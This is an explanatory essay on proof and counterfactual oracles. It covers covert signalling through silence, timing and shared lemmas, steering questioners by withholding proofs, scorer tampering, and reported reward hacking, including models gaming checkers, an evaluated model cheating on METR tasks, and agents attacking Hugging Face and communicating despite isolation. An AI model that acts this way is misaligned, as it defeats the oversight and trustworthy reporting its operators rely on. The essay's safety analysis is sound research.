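An NP-Oracle can prove a "yes" by giving the checker a valid answer that people don't see. It can't prove a "no", so people must treat silence as a "no". If the oracle stays silent on the first question, they write down a 1 and ask whether any valid answer begins with 10. If the oracle then cooperates, they arrive at 100. If it stays silent again, they write down 11, ask whether 110 is valid, and arrive at 110. The oracle can lead them to any of the three valid answers by choosing when to stay silent, so the rule about taking the first one gives no protection.

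With an IP-Oracle, a "no" counts only if the oracle proves it. For the second question, it must prove that neither 000 nor 001 is valid. If it fails to prove its reply to any question, the procedure stops without an answer. Operators should let a program ask all three questions and show them only the final result, which is either 011 or nothing. If they could see where the procedure stopped, the oracle could signal to them by stopping at the first, second or third question or not at all, a choice of four options that can carry two bits.

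A checker could easily try 000 and 001 itself. But with a 1,000-bit answer, a "no" to the first question rules out $2^{999}$ possibilities, which are too many to try. An interactive proof means the checker doesn't have to search them, but the prover may still have to, and the 2022 proposal leaves open how much work that would take. In practice, this probably limits the IP-Oracle to short answers, or to problems with enough structure for an easy proof that no earlier answer is valid.

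A canonical answer can also be harmful in itself. Christiano imagines a case in which almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity. The first cure in alphabetical order would then very likely be deadly, even though no AI had chosen it. To avoid this, people have to make safety a requirement in the question.

### Silence and timing as signals

If an AI may reply at any second within an hour, its choice of second carries almost 12 bits, far more than the reply itself. Reporting the result at a fixed time easily prevents this. In Christiano's scheme, the filter accepts a proof only during the first ten minutes and reports the result after exactly ten minutes, however long the genie took.

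Silence is harder to interpret, because people can't tell whether an oracle is unable to answer or refusing to. In *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagines a being that can answer only by pointing to evidence that any competent person can check, and notes that its failure to answer would show that no such evidence exists. This is true of a genie that knows everything and wants to help, but a hostile oracle's silence doesn't show whether the evidence exists.

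According to the 2022 proposal, an oracle's silence is a potentially fatal problem. The oracle could guide people towards a plan that suits it by withholding some proofs so that they ask different questions. For example, engineers who can't get a proof that a cautious design works may switch to a riskier design for which the oracle supplies a proof at once.

One remedy in the proposal is to try different AIs on problems of varying difficulty, and to modify or stop using any that seem to be holding back. Operators could also include theorems whose proofs they have but the oracle has never seen. If the oracle withholds one proof in ten at random, there is a more than 99% chance that it will withhold at least one from a set of 50 such theorems. But a clever oracle would not withhold at random, and an honest one will sometimes fail, so a missing proof is only weak evidence of withholding unless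 people know how hard the theorem is.

The other remedy is to commit in advance to a strategy that fixes which question comes next after each possible reply, so that people don't improvise when the oracle stays silent. According to the proposal, this could be a severe handicap if nobody can devise a strategy that achieves enough. The simplest strategy is a list of questions that people ask regardless of the replies. The oracle can't change the list by staying silent, but it can still determine which theorems people end up with. If it can prove all 30 theorems on a list, it can leave them with any of about a billion combinations. Christiano found one bit reassuring because people can think through both outcomes in advance. Nobody can do that for a billion combinations, so operators should prefer short lists and questions on which they could accept either result.

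### Whether one bit is worth having

Yudkowsky's sceptic grants that the provability oracle might be safe but objects that it is useless, because knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is provable would not save the world from dangerous AI. The institute's researchers spend most of their effort thinking up theorems, and they have almost never known exactly which theorem they wanted for more than about a week before moving on. The sceptic estimates that if researchers had always had such an oracle, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but the institute's field only a week or a month.

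The defender then suggests letting the oracle propose theorems as well, perhaps by outlining a design for a safe AI. The sceptic answers that this would bring the danger back. An oracle that chooses what to prove can convey a lot of information to its readers, and it could propose a design that has a valid proof but also contains a deadly trick the theorem doesn't cover.

A reader of the 2022 proposal raised a related objection. If people specify a piece of nanotechnology and get a 1, they learn that a suitable design exists but not what it looks like. The reply was that they can recover the whole design by asking further yes-or-no questions, as in the three-bit example. That answers the objection in principle, though proving each "no" takes work.

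*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* (Zoellner, 2023) gives 20 problems related to AI alignment that a very powerful proof oracle could help with. The first is to find an encryption scheme with a proof that quantum computers can't break it, and the second is to find a way to define programs whose effects are limited in space and time. But Zoellner's oracle does much more than Yudkowsky's. It turns a loosely worded problem into a formal one, finds objects with a given property and summarizes the proof for human readers. Each of these steps gives it choices that Yudkowsky's provability oracle doesn't have, so the list is a better guide to what people could do with a trusted oracle than to what they could do with one bit.

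Outside alignment, many questions already have settled wording. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that AI's greatest successes in mathematics have been answers to problems Paul Erdős posed in the mid-twentieth century. Engineers could ask for a circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers with fewer than a given number of gates, or for an input that crashes a particular program. The 2022 proposal lists designing software and hardware, finding security flaws and breaking encryption among the uses of an IP-Oracle, which would let people recover the actual design or flaw. According to the proposal, these uses should bring money and power, so the oracle would also be dangerous in the wrong hands.

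Even according to the proposal, none of these uses would be enough by itself to stop others from building a dangerous AI, which is Yudkowsky's standard. He seems to be right about research where people don't yet know which theorems to prove, but "useless" is too strong for mathematics and engineering, where a proof of a theorem from an old list can be very valuable.

Aaronson suggests asking questions whose answers people could check without any formal language, such as where the wreck of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 lies. This is a good question for an untrusted oracle because only the true location would lead searchers to the aircraft. One of his readers, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, pointed out that asking for a plan to solve climate change would be much worse, because the oracle would only need to give a plan that people expect to work. He suspected that an adversarial oracle would be far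 more likely to lead to dystopia than to utopia.

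## What training on machine scores teaches an oracle

A reward rule such as $R' = I_E V(q,a)$ determines how a training program changes an oracle, but it doesn't make the oracle want a high $R'$. After each scored answer, the program adjusts the oracle's parameters to make answers like those that passed more likely. This process could produce many different systems, which could pass the same checks for different reasons.

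Imagine three oracles that are equally good at proving theorems but have different aims:

| What the oracle aims at | Ordinary question | Chance to alter the score record | Chance to make later questions easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid proof of this theorem | proves it | ignores it | ignores it |
| A recorded score of 1 in this episode | proves it | takes it | ignores it |
| Recorded scores of 1 in every episode | proves it | takes it | takes it |

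If training contains only ordinary questions, all three produce valid proofs, so a sound checker gives them the same scores. AI safety researchers call the task of making the learned aim match the written reward "inner alignment".

### Hubinger, Christiano and Wei Dai

The researcher Evan Hubinger raised this problem about his own entry in *Contest*. In his scheme, the oracle answers a question, and in an erasure a person answers the same question with the oracle's help on smaller subquestions. A program then measures how far apart the two answers are. Hubinger thought there was a good chance he had written down the right reward, but said the scheme would not work because nothing guaranteed what goal the trained system would pursue. He expected most learned systems that pursue goals to have goals that extend beyond the erased case.

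He also tried to repair the reward. Copies of the oracle that answer different subquestions might cooperate by making people easier to predict, so he set the copies against one another. Let $\ell(a)$ be one copy's loss for its answer $a$, and let $c$ be the average loss of the others. Each copy's new loss is $\ell(a) - c$, so on paper it gains when the others do badly. But $c$ does not depend on $a$, and therefore

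$$\nabla\big(\ell(a) - c\big) = \nabla \ell(a).$$

Gradient descent, the standard training method, follows this slope, so it changes the model exactly as it did before the repair. Hubinger took this as a sign that gradient descent does not distinguish systems that optimize for one episode from systems that optimize for many. Likewise, rewarding each oracle with its checker score minus the average score of the others pushes the model in the same average direction as rewarding it with its score alone.

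Christiano objected to reasoning from incentives in general, including the argument that an oracle won't manipulate anyone because manipulation doesn't help it get a high reward. Such arguments assume that the trained oracle is trying to get a high reward, which nobody has shown. He wanted people to argue from selection instead, by showing that some possible model has the desired property and that training will find such a model. Wei Dai pointed out that this seemed to be an objection to the contest itself, since Armstrong had asked entrants to reason from incentives.

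Training a proof-writing oracle on a checker's scores selects for models whose proofs pass. If a model already has a habit of addressing its readers, this training neither strengthens nor removes the habit, as long as the habit doesn't affect the pass rate.

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai translates the counterfactual oracle into machine learning and lists supervised training as its first feature. In supervised training, someone supplies the correct output and the program adjusts the model towards it. A proof checker doesn't supply a correct output. It returns a 1 for any answer that passes, and the oracle has to find such an answer by trial, which makes this reinforcement learning. Wei Dai considered reinforcement learning less safe than supervised training because of reward hacking, in which a system raises its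 score without doing the task.

The other features of Wei Dai's version suit a checker better. The oracle keeps learning while people use it, so it can adapt to new kinds of question, although he warned that it might behave very badly while it adapts. If operators score every answer before release, people read only scored answers, so the oracle has no separate "real" episodes in which to behave differently. That protection covers only what the checker measures, and he named inner alignment among the problems his version leaves open.

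### Concern for later episodes

An oracle may be able to change what people ask next, even though it can't change whether a proof is valid. Suppose it has two valid proofs of a theorem, which the checker would both score 1, and one of them makes an easy line of research look promising. An oracle that cares about later scores would choose that one, because it could lead people to ask easier questions.

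Some training methods favour such an oracle. In a comment on Wei Dai's post, Ofer described a simple method that keeps a model unchanged after each success and replaces it with a random one after each failure. If an ordinary model succeeds in 90% of episodes, it would last ten episodes on average. A model that makes its future questions easier and succeeds in 99.9% of episodes would last 1,000. Even if chance produces the first kind 100 times as often, the second kind would be in use half the time.

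Ofer later agreed that this reasoning does not apply to gradient descent, which follows the slope of the current episode's loss. According to Christiano, most commonly used algorithms converge, at least roughly, on maximising reward within each episode. Hubinger named one exception, population-based training, in which developers train many models side by side and copy the successful ones. This method can directly reward performance across episodes.

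Hubinger also thought far-sighted systems might emerge without any such pressure, because they are more natural or easier for training to find. The boundary between episodes is artificial, and a system that has learned to plan ahead within an episode may keep planning past its end. Wei Dai doubted this for an oracle trained by gradient descent. An oracle that gives one answer has no later steps within the episode to plan for. And if some of the model's parameters control how far ahead it looks, he expected training to keep reducing them until the model looked no further than the current episode.

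Wei Dai's argument works if looking beyond the current episode lowers the oracle's score in that episode. An oracle that gives up a correct proof today to get easier questions tomorrow loses a point, and training corrects it. But if it has two valid proofs and chooses the one that helps it later, it gets the same score either way, so training doesn't correct the choice.

### When one oracle's answer reaches another

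Another comment on Wei Dai's post describes a failure that can occur even when no oracle is far-sighted. Several groups each build a counterfactual oracle to forecast the stock market, and each group uses its own random device to decide when to erase a forecast. When one group erases a forecast, the other groups' forecasts are still public, so each oracle learns from a world that the others have influenced.

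The 2017 experiment with 26 fictional companies shows how large the effect can be. Company 20 earns 6 if nobody publishes a forecast, and 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast if somebody does. Suppose two groups each erase 1% of their forecasts, independently. When the first oracle's forecast disappears, the second one's is still public 99% of the time. If both oracles learn to predict the average result of their erased episodes, they settle on a shared forecast $f$ with

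$$f = 0.01 \times 6 + 0.99 \times (4.2 + 0.6f),$$

which gives $f \approx 10.4$. That is almost the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5 that erasure should have prevented. If the two groups share one random device, so that both forecasts disappear together, the answer goes back to 6.

Proofs avoid this loop, because a proof's score doesn't depend on another oracle's answer. But oracles that write proofs can still affect one another through shared material. Suppose operators add every accepted lemma to a library that all their oracles use. The lemmas are true, but the first oracle decides which ones the second has available, and it can pass on a coded message in how it writes them. If the first oracle cares about the second one's score, it can supply shortcuts for questions it expects people to ask.

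In *Contest*, Wei Dai thought the danger was greater when one answer helps determine another's score, because an oracle can then make a given question easier to score well on. When questions simply follow one another, it can only change which questions come up. Christiano did not see why the distinction mattered much, since an oracle that cares about other episodes is a problem in either case.

The first case is especially bad in Hubinger's scheme, because a person reads the oracle's answers to subquestions and then writes the text that decides the main score. One participant noticed that the oracle could answer every question with an argument for repeating that same argument. If the argument persuades the person, the oracle's answer and the person's match perfectly, whereas a proof checker would give the argument a 0.

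### The scorer as a target

Turner compared a secure scorer to a strong box. Christiano replied that gradient descent would not optimise for hacking the scorer, and that the problem is one of inner alignment. He conceded that an oracle that gives itself a perfect score escapes further correction, but said the same is true of one that tampers with its training in any other way or copies itself to another machine.

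Wei Dai reasoned that designers want a system that minimises the actual distance between its answer and the correct label, rather than one that minimises the scorer's output. The two kinds of system behave identically until they have a chance to hack the scorer. He then noticed that even the first kind is unsafe, because it could reduce the actual distance by breaking out and changing the label. Designers would need a system that acts as if it had no influence on the label even when it does, which he thought was a rather unnatural kind of agent to train.

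A proof checker makes the second problem much smaller. Whether a text proves a theorem is a mathematical fact, and nothing an oracle does can change it. An oracle that aims at a valid proof of the given theorem therefore has no reason to tamper with the scorer, though one that aims to prove whatever theorem is on file might replace that theorem with an easier one. The first problem remains, because we can't tell from training on scores whether the oracle aims at a valid proof or at a recorded score of 1.

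In another online discussion, a critic objected that the counterfactual design depends on engineers outwitting a superintelligence. Someone replied that this is true of AI safety as a whole. The critic answered that a good proposal should make the system less likely to work against its operators, and that this design only moves the difficulty from the human reader to the scoring machine. The move still helps, because a simple program gives the oracle less to exploit than a person does, but the critic's main objection still applies to any oracle that has learned to pursue the score itself.

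### Passing the check without doing the task

Experiments can show how often training on checker scores goes wrong. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models puzzles about trains. In a simplified version, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

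A simple checker applies the model's answer to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the correct directions. This checker also accepts "train 0 goes east", which is no rule at all. The researchers therefore ran a second check on the same answer after renaming every train and car. A real rule still works, but a list of names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second. These are the results for some of the models on the 250 hardest puzzles:

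| Model | Puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

GPT-5 nano passed the simple check on about three quarters of these puzzles without finding a rule. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it had more computing time. Some answers were worded to make the list look like a rule, for example by saying that a train goes east if it has one of several named cars. Helff and colleagues suspect that training encourages models both to use the shortcut and to hide it, though we can't tell from an answer's form why a model chose it.

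The researchers attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because the models trained without it took none. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained, and two of the three OLMo models with this training also took no shortcuts. The third, OLMo-3.1, had more of this training than OLMo-3 32B and took 13 shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles.

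Helff and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the simple check as its reward and the other with the renaming check. In the first run, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By the end, the model scored about 3.5 points out of 10 higher on the simple check than on the renaming check. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. This is a single pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the reward.

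*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) similarly compared seven faulty checkers, each with a fault at a different stage, with an exact reward as the control. Training on one checker that accepted answers too readily lowered true reward in every repeated run, and training on a second lenient checker lowered it more. Operators may not notice this loss from the scores. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that average reward can rise while performance on the intended task falls, because the model produces more wrong answers that pass the checker.

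### Whether training creates the habit or inherits it

Researchers disagree about where these wrong answers come from. On one account, the model already gave them before reinforcement learning, which merely preserves them. On the other, reinforcement learning makes them more common. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a standard result that supports the first account. If training maximises the score while keeping the model close to its starting point, the ideal outcome is

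$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ before training, $r$ is the score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. A correct answer and a wrong answer that passes both score 1, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Say a model begins with 40% correct answers, 10% wrong answers that pass and 50% that fail. As the failures disappear, it approaches 80% correct and 20% wrong. It gives twice as many wrong answers that pass as before, but they still make up one in five of its passing answers.

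Real training differs from this because a model uses the same parameters for every question. If a wrong answer earns a reward on one question, the model becomes more likely to give it on others, and if it fails, less likely.

Li and colleagues trained a model on 64 multiplication problems, using one small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the model's accepted answers. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced that share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, so the small average rise might be chance. Larger training steps raised the share much further, by 60 percentage points in one setting. A control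 model with separate parameters for each problem showed almost no such pattern.

For an oracle that writes proofs, this suggests that a checker bug that can be exploited on every theorem is more dangerous than a mistake in one formal statement, because training would tend to strengthen exploits of the bug and weaken exploits of the mistake. Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to the checker that removed equally many errors, and the resulting models differed by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy. Operators should therefore first fix the faults that the model can exploit on many questions. The experiment used models with about 100,000 parameters and tested single-digit multiplication, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

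For an oracle that people trust with many subjects, it matters more whether the habit also spreads to different tasks. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and others in which reward hacking in production training led to broader misalignment. They also cite a comparison of leaky and stricter software tests that points the other way, since a trained model's wrong programs seemed to be ones it had already produced before training. Li and colleagues hypothesize that both findings can hold because training mostly passes on a small existing fault in some settings and strengthens a widely useful one in others.

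The *Countdown-Code* (2026) test environment lets researchers measure such cheating exactly. A model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but it also has access to the file that tests its solution. It has cheated if its solution passes the test but the arithmetic is wrong. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) found that a model trained there with only the test as a reward quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a second reward for resembling human demonstrations nearly eliminated the cheating, even though 10% of the demonstrations cheated. The paper warns that this won't always work. The second reward would also make the score depend partly on a reader's judgment again, because another model has to judge how human the answer looks, and an oracle could learn to write for that judge.

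### Models that went after the scorer

More capable systems have gone beyond shortcuts in their answers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task did not allow, and METR detected a higher rate of this than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depends almost entirely on how one treats those attempts:

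| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and it is the one a scorer that records only passes and failures would have produced. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

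METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the models misbehaved openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If later models cheated much less, METR might become more concerned, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. An oracle's operators would face the same doubt if they penalised every exploit they found and then stopped finding any.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks when about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and cared less about stealing answers. Many of the agents had been given impossible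 tasks by mistake, which resembles asking an oracle to prove a false theorem. They already knew how to produce an answer that looked correct, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

The incident is also relevant to whether agents care about episodes other than their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Some then risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help the rest. A system that cared only about its own score would not normally do this, although some of these agents thought they had already lost any chance of a good score. The investigators also found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers.

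Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied on data the company supplied. They did not investigate the earlier incidents in training, so their report can't show which rewards, if any, taught the agents to behave this way. In a shorter account under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased internal model and roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How much these systems resemble an oracle

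The agents in METR's tests and in the Hugging Face attack could take many steps, use tools and see the result of each step. An oracle gives one answer from a sealed buffer. It can't test the scorer, look for passwords or adjust its plan after a failed attempt, so it would have to break its isolation before it could carry out that kind of attack.

The puzzle and multiplication experiments are much closer to an oracle's situation. Their models each gave a single answer, without touching the scorer, and still learned to pass without doing the task. Limiting the model to one answer per episode doesn't prevent this, because training runs for thousands of episodes and reinforces whatever passes, including exploits the model first produced by accident.

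Sealing the buffer also doesn't change what a model learned before it became an oracle. In 2026, a developer building a powerful oracle would probably start with a general model already trained on software tasks with tools and automatic tests. That model may have a habit of looking for weaknesses in its scorer, and sound proof checking would correct this only where the habit lowers the pass rate. A prover trained only on formal mathematics would have had fewer chances to learn about scorers and readers, but it would be of little use for questions outside mathematics.
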